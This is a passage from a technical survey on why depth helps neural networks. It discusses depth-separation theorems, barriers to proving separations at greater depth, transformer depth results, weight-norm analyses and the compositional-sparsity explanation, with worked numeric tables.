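Much deeper networks would not improve this guarantee. At the faster rate, W and L are both of order ε^(−d/(2s)), so their product is of order ε^(−d/s), the same as for Tang's network up to logarithms. By the VC argument, no ReLU architecture can approximate the whole class with a much smaller product. In this analysis, extreme depth therefore reduces the number of weights needed but not the number of training examples.

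## Proofs that shallow networks cannot match deep ones

Yarotsky's lower bounds on network size for smooth targets grow only as the permitted error shrinks, so a shallow network of moderate accuracy may still be practical. Depth separations are stronger results. Each proves that a deep network of moderate size can compute or approximate a particular target function, and that shallower networks cannot come close to it without being enormous. These are lower bounds on the approximation error of shallow networks, so better proofs will not remove the disadvantage.

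### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network with a single input x has a piecewise linear output, and the number of pieces limits how often it can rise and fall. If all the outputs of one hidden layer are linear on an interval, a unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum that is also linear there. The unit then applies max(0, t), which adds at most one breakpoint, where the sum crosses zero. A layer of m units therefore cuts each such interval into at most m + 1 parts. With h hidden layers of m units each, the output has at most (m + 1)^h pieces. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with the number of units per layer when the number of layers is fixed.

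The sawtooth from the squaring network comes close to this limit. Composing the tent function 30 times gives 2^30 pieces, about a billion. One hidden layer of 2^j units can compute j compositions at once, so the same sawtooth has networks of many shapes:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
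| 5 | 64 | 320 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 |

Given the piece count, a network with equally wide layers could use at most one fewer unit per layer than these figures. Adding a second hidden layer reduces the total number of units by a factor of about 16,000, while going from 10 to 30 hidden layers saves only 20.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) shows that a shallow network cannot match the sawtooth even approximately. The proof counts how often a function crosses the level 1/2. The sawtooth crosses this level once on every piece. Suppose another function crosses it at most a quarter as often. Between its crossings, the other function stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth alternates, so it is on the wrong side about half the time, except near its own crossings. Telgarsky's inequality shows that the two functions lie on opposite sides throughout at least 1/2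 − 1/4 = 1/4 of the sawtooth's intervals. On such an interval the sawtooth is on average 1/4 away from 1/2, so the average error is at least about 1/16.

### Telgarsky's theorem

For every whole number k ≥ 1 and any number d of inputs, Telgarsky constructs a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units and only d + 4 distinct parameters. Every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over the unit cube. The deep network takes one of the inputs and applies the tent function k³ + 4 times in succession. Each application uses three units in two layers, because here the tent's output also passes through a ReLU unit.

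Taken literally, the theorem is weak for small k. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem excludes only shallow networks with up to 1,024. The excluded size first exceeds the deep network's own size at k = 13, where the deep network has 4,402 layers. But the proof gives much more than the theorem. By Telgarsky's count, a ReLU network with m units in l layers has at most 2(2m/l)^l intervals between crossings, whereas the target has more than 2^(k³+4). Requiring the shallow network to have at least a quarter as many gives the last column:

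| k | Deep network: layers, units | Units excluded by the theorem, k layers | Units excluded by the crossing count, k layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24, 36 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 62, 93 | 8 | 967 |
| 4 | 136, 204 | 16 | about 156,000 |
| 10 | 2,008, 3,012 | 1,024 | about 7 × 10^30 |

The result extends beyond ReLU networks, including to convolutional networks with units that take a maximum. In a version for boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, matching the deep network requires about 2^(k³) tree nodes in total. Mukherjee and Talukdar observe that the separation appears even with one input, so it comes from repeated composition rather than the geometry of high-dimensional space.

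The difficulty is that the targets are extreme. At k = 3 the sawtooth has 2^30 teeth, each less than a billionth wide, and its slope is about two billion. Near 1, a standard 32-bit floating-point number is too coarse to identify which tooth an input belongs to. The correct labels for photographs or sentences are unlikely to flip back and forth that rapidly as the input changes.

### One extra layer with many inputs

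Telgarsky compares networks of k layers with networks of roughly k³ layers, which leaves open whether a single extra layer can matter. Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved that it can in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. They found a function of d inputs that a depth-3 network of polynomial size (at most some fixed power of d) can compute, while depth-2 networks need exponential width to approximate it to a certain accuracy. Their function's steepness is also polynomial in d, unlike the exponential steepness of the sawtooth, and they place no limit on the weights.

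Each hidden unit in a depth-2 network depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies along one direction and is constant across all the others. Suppose the target function is radial, meaning it depends only on the length of the input vector, and it oscillates quickly as that length changes. In high dimensions, a function that varies along a single direction has very little in common with such a target, so a depth-2 network needs units in a huge number of directions to approximate it. A depth-3 network avoids this problem by approximating the square of each input in its first hidden layer. These squares add up to the squared length, and the second hidden layer approximates the oscillating function of that one number.

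Amit Daniely gave a shorter proof in 2017 for inputs made of two vectors, each of length 1, with a target that depends on their inner product (the sum of the products of their entries). One example is the sine of πd³t, where t is the inner product. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues restate the theorem in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024): a depth-2 ReLU network whose weights are at most 2^d needs a width of order 2^(cd log d), for some constant c > 0, to get the error below 10^(−4). A depth-3 network can reach any error ε with a number of units that is polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε.

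In both theorems the target gets steeper as d grows. Dividing the target by its steepness makes it gentle, but it also divides the error that the theorem guarantees by the same factor. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) puts several results on the same scale by fixing the steepness and shrinking the inputs to a ball of radius about 1. Small depth-2 networks must then make an error of order d^(−5) on Eldan and Shamir's target and d^(−3) on Daniely's. With 100 inputs and constants ignored, these errors are 10^(−10) and 10^(−6), so a small depth-2 network could get within a hundred-thousandth of either rescaled target without contradicting the theorems. It was also unclear whether the difficulty came from the number of inputs or from the extreme precision.

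Safran and colleagues settled this with a target whose steepness, error and range of inputs all stay fixed as d grows. Their target has 4d inputs and is based on a function that multiplies two binary strings entry by entry, adds up the products, and outputs whether the sum is odd. Earlier work had shown that depth-2 threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold units with binary inputs, need exponential size to compute this function on every input. To extend this to approximation, Safran and colleagues randomly rewrite an input without changing the correct answer. A network that is accurate on most inputs will then be accurate on most rewritten versions of any given input, and combining its answers on enough of these versions gives the right answer for every input. So a depth-2 network's average error stays above 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d, while a depth-3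 network of polynomial size can reach any accuracy.

This theorem no longer needs a steep target, but it still needs unusual data, since most of its inputs lie close to a discrete set of exponentially many points. Safran and colleagues cite another theorem that, for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, depth-2 networks of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded steepness to a fixed accuracy. A separation this strong is therefore impossible for evenly spread inputs.

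### Gaussian inputs

A more natural distribution is the standard Gaussian, in which the inputs are independent and follow the bell curve. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, prove a separation for it, with every theorem checked by computer in the language Lean. Their target is sin(4π√d × ‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. For a small enough error ε, and leaving out constants, the required widths are

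depth 2: at least 2^(d/4) / (d + log(1/ε))²,

depth 3: at most d^(5/2) × (d + log(1/ε)) / ε.

Both formulas apply to networks whose weights and biases are at most a constant times d + log(1/ε). A more general form of the depth-2 bound limits each hidden unit's contribution to the output instead of its weights. If the root-mean-square size of every contribution is at most M, the width must be at least of order 2^(d/4)/M. With M, ε and all constants fixed, the formulas give:

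| Inputs d | Depth 2, fixed contributions: 2^(d/4) | Depth 2, weights up to order d: 2^(d/4)/d² | Depth 3: d^(7/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 3.4 × 10^3 | 1.0 × 10^7 |
| 200 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| 400 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^9 |

At 100 inputs, the depth-2 formula with limited weights is smaller than the depth-3 formula, and the other depth-2 formula is only about three times as large as the depth-3 one. The theorem then proves no advantage for depth, although one may exist. The formula with limited weights overtakes the depth-3 formula at about 160 inputs, but the true constants could change that number considerably. At 400 inputs, the gap is at least 15 orders of magnitude.

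The proof bounds how much a hidden unit, which responds to only one direction of the input, can help approximate a radial function. Because the target is unchanged by rotation, a unit can help only through the part of its output that remains after averaging over all rotations. Bortolotto and colleagues split each function into polynomial components of different degrees. Averaging multiplies the size of a unit's degree-n component by √K_n, where K_n is the average nth power of one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. When n equals the number of inputs, d, this factor is at most 2^(−d/4), or about 3 × 10^(−8) for 100 inputs.

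The proof must also show that much of the target lies in these high degrees. With 100 inputs, ‖x‖² is usually within about 14 of 100, and the sine completes about 566 waves over that range. A polynomial in ‖x‖² of degree below 50 can change sign at most 49 times, so it cannot follow most of these waves. Each unit therefore captures only a tiny part of the target's high-degree component, and the network needs about 2^(d/4) units. The proof needs the limit on weights because, without it, units with enormous contributions could almost cancel each other and leave a useful remainder.

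This target is still far from anything practical. A typical input has length 10, and the sine completes a full wave whenever the length changes by 0.0025.

### Why proofs stop at depth 3

Existing results compare depth 2 with depth 3, or a small number of layers with a much larger number that grows with the problem. They don't show that depth 4 is weaker than depth 5, or depth 10 than depth 20. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) reported that despite much effort nobody had separated depth 3 from any larger constant depth, and explained why separations at greater depths are hard to prove.

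If a ReLU network of polynomial width, constant depth k and arbitrarily large weights can approximate a function with values of polynomial size, then so can a network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial weights, under mild assumptions on the inputs. Most layers of the new network act as a threshold circuit, and a shallower circuit would give a shallower network. A proof that the function needs many ReLU layers would therefore show that the circuit needs many layers too. Separating ReLU networks of depth k ≥ 4 from those of a larger constant depth would thus also separate threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from deeper ones.

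For k = 5, that would settle whether depth-3 threshold circuits are weaker than circuits of some larger constant depth, a question that has been open for decades. For k ≥ 6 there is a further obstacle. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a broad class of arguments, called natural proofs, cannot establish such limits on circuits if pseudorandom functions exist, as most computer scientists believe they do. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient test can tell them from random ones. The obstacle concerns methods of proof, so it doesn't imply that layers beyond the fourth are useless.

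There is no such barrier between depth 3 and larger constant depths, but the known targets cannot prove a separation there. For continuous inputs, the targets available in 2020 were radial, could be reduced to radial ones, or depended on a single input. Vardi and Shamir prove that for these functions, constant depths above 3 add no power beyond a polynomial change in size. The piece count explains most of this. Three hidden layers of 100 units produce at most 101³ pieces along a line, so one hidden layer of about a million units can reproduce any function of one variable that they compute. That is many more than 300 units, but this theory counts both sizes as polynomial.

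*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) is about "benign" functions, which are easy to compute and have at most polynomial steepness. Proving that polynomial-size networks of depth 6 or more cannot approximate such a function would require overcoming the natural-proofs barrier, even if the deeper network's depth grows with the number of inputs. Telgarsky's result avoids this barrier because his target function has exponentially many teeth.

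### Transformers and written-out steps

For transformers, the relevant theorems concern tasks with many dependent steps instead of oscillating curves. Suppose every token in a text names the position of another token, and the task is to follow this chain for 1,024 steps. In one layer, each token can use attention to copy the position named by the token it points to, which is two steps along the chain. Each further layer doubles this distance, so ten layers reach 1,024 steps. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of the number of steps.

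William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and uses numbers with on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. Computer scientists conjecture that no such circuits can compute the combined effect of n shuffles of five objects. If they are right, no fixed number of layers can do this for every n. A depth proportional to log n is enough, because the network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. The lower bound on depth relies on a conjecture because, as Vardi and Shamir note, nobody has proved that circuits of polynomial depth can compute anything that these constant-depth circuits cannot.

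A transformer with few layers can also solve the task by writing out the arrangement after every shuffle. It reads each token back in after writing it, so every token gives it another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that with polynomially many written steps, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Written steps can therefore replace layers, but 1,000 shuffles then take about 1,000 sequential passes, while the deeper network needs only ten rounds of combining within a single pass.

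### The median is easier than expected

A task that seems to require many steps may still need only constant depth. Finding the median of d numbers looks harder than finding the maximum, because the maximum of several groups' maxima is the overall maximum, whereas the median of several groups' medians need not be the overall median. Even for the maximum, the best earlier approximation with width proportional to d had a depth of order log log d. Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026), in *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, nevertheless approximate the median at constant depth for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube:

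| Depth | Width, up to constants | Width for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | slightly more than d^(5/3) | slightly more than 100,000 |
| 46 | d | 1,000 |

The depth-3 network compares all pairs of numbers in its first hidden layer. Its second hidden layer counts how many others each number exceeds and passes on the one with the right count. The depth-46 network repeatedly estimates a window around the median and sets all numbers outside it to zero. After four rounds, few enough numbers remain for the network to pack them into a much shorter list and sort it by comparing pairs. Besides an adjustable error, the two deeper networks have one that is exponentially small in a power of d. All three constructions need larger weights for greater accuracy.

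Depth still reduces the number of units needed here, but only by a power of d, and the width must be at least proportional to d at any depth. The result also depends on allowing a small error. Dutta and colleagues prove that computing the median exactly at constant depth requires a width that grows faster than d.

### Weights that compound across layers

The separations above mostly measure a network's size by its number of units. Telgarsky's earlier paper on the sawtooth, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), notes that the benefit of depth could depend on this choice. Because k compositions give a Lipschitz constant of 2^k, an analysis of estimation error based on Lipschitz constants can "erase the benefits of depth".

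In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Julia Nakhleh and Robert Nowak turn this remark into a theorem. Apart from details about the first layer, their norm of a function is the smallest path norm among all networks of a given depth that compute or closely approximate it, with no limit on width. The path norm here adds up products of absolute weights instead of squared weights. For functions of one variable on the interval from −1 to 1, they prove that

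norm at depth L ≤ norm at depth 2 ≤ 2 × norm at depth L

for every depth L ≥ 2. Replacing a network of any depth by a wide one of depth 2 therefore at most doubles the norm, and the factor 2 cannot be improved.

The proof tracks changes in slope. At depth 2, the norm of a piecewise linear function is roughly the sum of the sizes of all its slope changes, plus a term for its height and slope at one end. ReLU replaces the negative parts of the function with zero, which creates new slope changes where the function crosses zero. Suppose the function falls through zero with slope −a and later rises through zero with slope b. Its slope changes by at least a + b in between. After ReLU, the slope goes from −a to 0 and then from 0 to b, a total change of a + b, so the new slope changes add up to no more than the ones they replace. Nakhleh and Nowak add a term for each end of the interval, where a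 dip below zero may be incomplete, and show that ReLU never increases the resulting quantity. It is at most 2 for the linear functions in the first layer, and this bound holds however many layers follow.

The sawtooth therefore requires a large norm at every depth. After L compositions it has 2^L − 1 creases between 0 and 1, and the slope changes by 2^(L+1) at each. Its norm is at least (2^L − 1)2^L, which is more than a million for L = 10. The deep network can use small individual weights only because their effects multiply. The absolute values of the tent's output weights, 2 and −4, sum to 6, so each composition multiplies the path norm by 6. Dividing the tent by 6 prevents this growth, but ten compositions then produce a single tent about 0.0000085 high instead of a sawtooth.

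Nakhleh and Nowak show that a function of several inputs with a small norm cannot oscillate much along any straight line, whatever the network's depth. But they also describe pyramid-shaped functions of two or more variables whose norm is finite at depth 3 and infinite at depth 2.

### Fewer examples at depth 3

Deeper networks still have an advantage when networks are measured by the sum of the squares of all their weights, the quantity limited by weight decay, a common training penalty. Parkinson and colleagues compare learners that choose networks of unlimited width with a small training error and a small sum of squares. Their target function is a variant of Daniely's, a sawtooth with a number of teeth proportional to d, applied to the inner product of two vectors of length 1. They prove two results about the number of training examples.

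- At depth 2, with fewer than 2^(cd) examples for some constant c > 0, the expected squared error is at least 0.0001 for large d. This holds even if someone who knows the true error chooses the best balance between fit and weight size.
- At depth 3, on the order of d^15/ε² examples are enough to reach a squared error of ε, with high probability.

The depth-2 lower bound holds because a depth-2 network can fit m training examples exactly with a sum of squares that grows only slightly faster than m, so the learner never needs a larger one. Approximating the target requires an exponentially large sum of squares, which the learner will not reach until it has exponentially many examples.

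To prove that depth 3 beats depth 2, Parkinson and colleagues apply to depth-3 networks the same kind of capacity bound by Neyshabur and colleagues that grows exponentially with depth. The bound is good enough here because, with depth fixed at 3, it grows only as a power of the sum of squared weights. If M is a third of that sum and m is the number of training examples, the gap between test and training error is at most of order M³/√m. The target requires M of order d^(5/2), so M³ is of order d^(7.5). Keeping the gap small therefore takes m of order d^15, which is the d^15 in the theorem.

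Parkinson and colleagues also prove that the advantage cannot be reversed. For inputs spread evenly over pairs of vectors of length 1, if depth-2 learners can learn a family of functions from polynomially many examples, so can depth-3 learners. The numbers are less impressive than the contrast between polynomial and exponential suggests. With d = 100, d^15 is 10^30 examples, although they expect that far fewer would do. A squared error of 0.0001 is also small compared with the error of about 0.2 from always answering 0. The theorem assumes that training finds a suitable balance between fit and weight size, so it leaves out optimisation error.

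The limit of a factor of 2 applies to one input, while Parkinson and colleagues let the number of inputs grow, so these results do not conflict with it. The norms also depend differently on depth. Doubling every weight in a network without biases multiplies the sum of squares by 4 at any depth, but it multiplies the output, and with it Nakhleh and Nowak's norm, by 2^L. In the sawtooth network, each composition adds only about 40 to the sum of squares, so ten compositions bring it to around 400, while Nakhleh and Nowak's norm is over a million.

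Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many separations based on rapidly oscillating functions depend on this compounding. They are right about the sawtooth, where the number of layers grows, but compounding explains much less at depth 3, where weights can compound only three times. An inequality in their paper bounds their norm by (sum of squares/L)^(L/2), which is M^(3/2) at depth 3. For the target of Parkinson and colleagues, this bound is of order d^(15/4), which is still polynomial. At depth 2, the two norms agree up to a constant and both are exponential. The third layer therefore keeps its exponential advantage for this target even when measured in the norm under which one-dimensional networks gain almost nothing from depth.

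## Proofs about functions composed of simpler functions

Most separation proofs use target functions that would not arise in practice. The leading explanation for the success of depth is that practical targets are compositional, meaning they are built by feeding simple functions of few variables into one another, and that deep networks can copy this structure while shallow ones cannot. This structure appears in pictures, which contain objects made of parts, and in sentences, which contain phrases made of words.

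### A tree with eight inputs

Poggio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function of eight variables. At the bottom, four functions each combine two neighbouring inputs (x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, and so on). Two functions in the middle each combine two of these results, and one function at the top combines the last two. Each of the seven parts therefore has only two inputs. The matching network replaces each part with a small network that has one hidden layer.

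Suppose there are d inputs and each part has s bounded derivatives. (More exactly, the largest absolute values of the part and of its partial derivatives up to order s sum to at most 1.) Leaving out constants, the numbers of parameters that guarantee an error of at most ε are

one hidden layer: ε^(−d/s),

matching deep network: (d − 1) × ε^(−2/s).

With s = 1, and d − 1 rounded up to d, a shallow network needs ε^(−d) parameters and a deep network needs d × ε^(−2). For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters for the shallow network and 800 for the deep one. The deep network only has to approximate d − 1 functions of two variables, so d no longer appears in the exponent.

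The advantage depends heavily on the smoothness s. These are the unrounded formulas for d = 8 and ε = 0.1:

| Bounded derivatives s | One hidden layer | Matching deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 |

When the simpler functions are very smooth, the gap appears only at higher accuracy. At s = 8 and ε = 0.001, the formulas give 1,000 and 39.

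The constants also include the effect of errors accumulating from level to level. Under the stated limit on derivatives, the errors of the three levels only add up. Each part must then be accurate to 0.033, which raises the deep network's count from 700 to 6,300, still far below 100 million.

### What the comparison leaves unproved

The figure of 100 million is the best possible guarantee for all smooth functions of eight variables. Tree functions are a small subset of these, and shallow networks can compute some of them with few units. For example, the average of eight numbers is a tree of two-number averages, and one hidden layer with two ReLU units computes it exactly. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and write that it seems natural to assume an exponential lower bound for tree functions too, since a shallow network has no general way to exploit the tree.

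They also claim to prove a lower bound for a new example, but the theorem cannot be right as stated. The targets have the form f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ has four bounded derivatives and f₂ is a function of one number whose fourth derivative is bounded. According to the theorem, the worst error of shallow networks with N units stays above a fixed constant however large N is, while deeper networks reach an error of order N^(−4/d). If the lower derivatives of f₂ are also bounded, the whole target has four bounded derivatives, and their first theorem gives shallow networks the rate N^(−4/d) too. If they are not bounded, f₂ can multiply its input by an arbitrarily large number, so the worst error of deep networks is unbounded as well. The solid evidence that shallow networks fail on some compositional functions therefore still comes from the depth separations proved by Telgarsky, by Eldan and Shamir,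 and in later work.

### Learning such functions from noisy examples

A small network with a low approximation error may still need many examples. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out how many, for targets composed of several stages and observed with random noise. Let each component of stage i depend on t_i variables and have smoothness β_i. (A Lipschitz function has smoothness 1, the square root has 1/2, and larger values correspond roughly to the number of bounded derivatives.) With n examples, the average squared error is, up to constants and logarithms, the largest over all stages of

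n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)), where β_i* = β_i × the product of min(β_j, 1) over all later stages j.

For the tree with Lipschitz parts, β* = 1 and t = 2, so the rate is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/5) for a Lipschitz function of eight variables without known structure. With a million examples, the two rates are 0.001 and 0.063. Schmidt-Hieber also proves, under mild conditions on the stages, that no method can improve on the compositional rate by more than a constant factor on the worst target.

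The product in β_i* shows when composition makes learning harder. A stage that is at least Lipschitz doesn't reduce the effective smoothness of earlier stages, but a rougher stage multiplies it by its own smoothness, which is less than 1. In a chain of ten functions of one variable, each with smoothness 1/2, the first stage has an effective smoothness of 1/1,024. The rate is then n^(−1/513), as slow as for a Lipschitz function of 1,024 variables. This rate is also a lower bound, so for targets of this kind the error itself gets worse as the number of stages grows, whatever network one uses.

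The upper bound contains a factor of L log²n for L hidden layers, so it grows with depth. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof, and limits it to order log³n by choosing L of order log n. With a million examples, log³n is still about 2,600, which turns the rate of 0.001 into a vacuous bound of 2.6 even before constants.

The theorem also requires an unusually deep and sparse network. For the three-level tree and a million examples, the network needs at least 180 hidden layers with on the order of 1,000 units each. A fully connected network of that shape has about 180 million weights, but only about 14,000 of them can be nonzero. Training must also come close to the lowest error that any such network can reach on the examples. If the gap between the training error and that minimum is larger than the bound, the test error is of the same order as the gap.

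Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet methods, which add up fixed local wave shapes. For a target that applies one Lipschitz function to the sum of eight inputs, the error of wavelet methods cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/5), while deep networks reach n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors. This does not show an advantage of depth, because a network with one hidden layer can also represent the target with few units, since each unit can add the inputs.

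### Every efficiently computable function qualifies

Poggio and Fraser (2024) address whether real targets are compositional in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*. They state that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse, meaning that it is a composition of few parts that each depend on few inputs. For a function of d inputs, "efficiently" means in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of d. "Few parts" means that the number of parts is also at most some fixed power of d, and "few inputs" means a constant number.

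In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) treat this as a conjecture and prove it for functions of bits. They rewrite a program that runs for T steps as a circuit with on the order of T log T logic gates, then replace each gate that has many inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 ANDs in four levels. The resulting circuit has polynomially many parts with two inputs each, as the definition requires. They conclude that a theory of deep learning must include compositional sparsity because it explains how deep networks escape the curse of dimensionality.

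The theorem is correct. Nearly all yes-or-no functions of d bits require exponentially large circuits, so no network of manageable size could compute them. If labeling photographs correctly required computing such a function, deep learning would fail at it.

But the figure of 800 parameters does not apply to the circuit, because that theorem requires a tree of smooth functions. A circuit works on bits, and the first binary digit of a number jumps as the number passes 1/2. Poggio's paper on Turing computability handles real numbers by rounding them to a fixed number of bits and replacing every gate with a small group of units. One ReLU unit computes AND exactly, as max(0, a + b − 1). The size of the network depends on the running time of the program, not on ε^(−2). If a program takes d³ steps on d = 1,000 inputs, the resulting circuit has on the order of 30 billion gates, and it may also have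 many levels.

### Whether the property predicts when depth helps

If nearly every target of interest is compositionally sparse, the property cannot separate targets that need depth from targets that do not. Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, is compositionally sparse but does not need depth. It can be computed by a tree of XORs, which for 1,024 inputs has ten levels and 1,023 nodes, or 2,046 ReLU units at two per node. But parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a network with one hidden layer can compute it with fewer units, 1,024, by making its output rise and fall as the sum increases.

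The second function is the parity of the entry-by-entry products of two bit strings, which Safran and colleagues used to separate depth 2 from depth 3. Its tree is the same as the first function's, with an extra level of ANDs at the bottom. Both functions are compositionally sparse in the same way, but only the second needs a third layer.

Poggio and colleagues cite a theorem by Johan Håstad as a sign that shallow ReLU networks should have difficulty with products of many numbers, which reduce to parity when every number is 1 or −1. But the theorem concerns shallow circuits of AND and OR gates. It does not apply to units that can add up all their inputs, and a small shallow network of such units can compute parity.

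Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, makes the testable prediction that most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward steps can be deleted, leaving each unit with a number of inputs that does not depend on the model's width. He argues that if efficient computability implies compositional sparsity, these steps must consist of parts with few inputs. He cites reports that language models can lose up to 99% of their weights in some regimes without significant harm. Removing that many from a model of width 7,168 would still leave about 72 inputs per unit, so a more telling test would be whether this number stays constant in wider models.

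The prediction also does not follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function. A trained network could compute the same function with dense weights, so failing to prune it would not refute the theorem. Pruning it successfully would not show that the network needs its layers, either.

Danhofer and colleagues discuss two rival explanations. The inputs may lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, or the target may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Either could remove the curse of dimensionality, and the second would do so even for a network with one hidden layer. They object that real data may not lie on surfaces of low enough dimension, and that proofs about weighted sums mostly cover networks of two or three layers trained by artificial procedures. These criticisms are fair, but compositional sparsity faces a similar one, because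 a proof that a good network exists does not explain how training finds it.

### The unknown tree and the cost of finding it

The theorem for eight inputs assumes that the network's connections already match the target's tree. In practice the tree is unknown, and there are 315 ways to arrange eight inputs in a balanced binary tree and about 640 million ways for sixteen. Poggio and colleagues point out that the network's graph only needs to contain the target's graph. A large fully connected network contains all these trees, so the approximation result still holds when the tree is unknown, but training has to find the useful connections.

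Some compositionally sparse functions are believed to be infeasible to learn from examples. The pseudorandom functions behind the natural-proofs barrier are one example. They are compositionally sparse because anyone who has the secret key can compute them quickly. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that no efficient procedure can learn all circuits of polynomial size from examples if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

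The only difficulty here is optimisation error. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the function outputs 0 or 1. Some network of moderate size computes the function exactly, so there is no approximation error. Describing one such function takes 128 bits, so a key that fits 10,000 examples perfectly has a test error of at most 0.07, with 99% confidence, by the bit-counting guarantee from the experiments on compression. The examples contain enough information, but no efficient procedure can extract it. Poggio argues that optimisation escapes the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters is not exponential. This example shows that a small number of parameters does not guarantee efficient optimisation.

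Danhofer and colleagues accept the limit and state that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but does not guarantee efficient learning. They first reply that the limit concerns the worst case. Many subclasses are learnable, such as polynomials that have few terms and take bits as inputs, or functions whose complicated terms build on simpler ones. Proofs about training have to establish which target functions belong to a learnable subclass.

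Another reply is that training data often include intermediate results. If there are separate examples for every part of the tree, each part is an easy problem with two inputs, and the pseudorandom function would be no harder to learn than its individual gates. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that text works partly in this way, because people write down the steps of an argument, and that a language model benefits similarly when it writes out its own steps. This is plausible for arithmetic or proofs, but less clear for labelled photographs, because their edges and parts are not labelled.

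The architecture can also supply part of the tree. Convolutional networks read small neighbouring patches, and Poggio and colleagues attribute their advantage to this locality rather than to the reuse of one filter at every position. Poggio concedes that without such local connections, finding the structure often requires a dense network with far more weights than the final function needs. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions whether ordinary training can discover the parts, and which decomposition it would find when a function has several.

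### Bounds for networks with dense weights

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires almost all of the network's weights to be zero, which is not true of most networks in use. Two later papers limit the size of the weights instead of the number that are nonzero. Their error bounds multiply different quantities across stages, which largely determines how much each bound grows with depth.

Jacot, Choi and Wen (2025), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, study a chain of L stages, each a network with one very wide hidden layer, that pass only a few numbers to one another. (Merging the adjacent matrices gives an ordinary network of depth L + 1.) If the training error is small, the squared test error is at most of order R/√n, where

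R = K₁K₂⋯K_L × Σ (F_i/K_i) × √(d_i + d_(i−1)).

Here K_i is the Lipschitz constant of stage i, and d_i is the number of values it passes on. F_i measures how much total weight a single hidden layer of any width needs to compute the stage. Dividing by K_i cancels the stage's own constant, so each F_i is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the other stages. Later stages magnify errors, as in the layer-by-layer formula, and earlier ones can stretch the range of inputs over which stage i must be accurate. If all stages have the same K, F and number of outputs, R is proportional to L × K^(L−1). R then grows linearly with the number of stages when K = 1, and exponentially when K is larger.

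The bound improves on older ones because it uses each stage's Lipschitz constant instead of the spectral norms of its matrices. For example, a function of one number that zigzags between slopes 1 and −1 with 100 creases has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But each crease needs a unit that changes the slope by 2, so the product of the spectral norms of the function's two matrices is at least 200. For ten such stages, the product of spectral norms is at least 10^23, while R is at most about 3,300.

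Jacot and colleagues then prove that networks with a penalty on R learn compositional targets. For a target made of parts with two inputs and one bounded derivative, the rate is n^(−2/7), regardless of the number of levels. This is slower than Schmidt-Hieber's n^(−1/2), perhaps only because of the method of proof. With a penalty based on spectral norms, each difficult stage worsens the exponent. For a chain of ten stages that each turn two numbers into two others, the rate slows from n^(−2/7) to n^(−1/17). With a million examples, n^(−2/7) is 0.019 and n^(−1/17) is 0.44.

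Their results also cover targets that are not trees. Suppose the first stage reduces 15 numbers to 3, perhaps by removing a symmetry such as the orientation of an object, and has eight bounded derivatives. The second stage is a rougher function of those 3 numbers, with only two bounded derivatives. The guaranteed rate is n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−4/19) for a function of 15 variables with two derivatives and no known structure. With a million examples, these rates are about 0.004 and 0.055.

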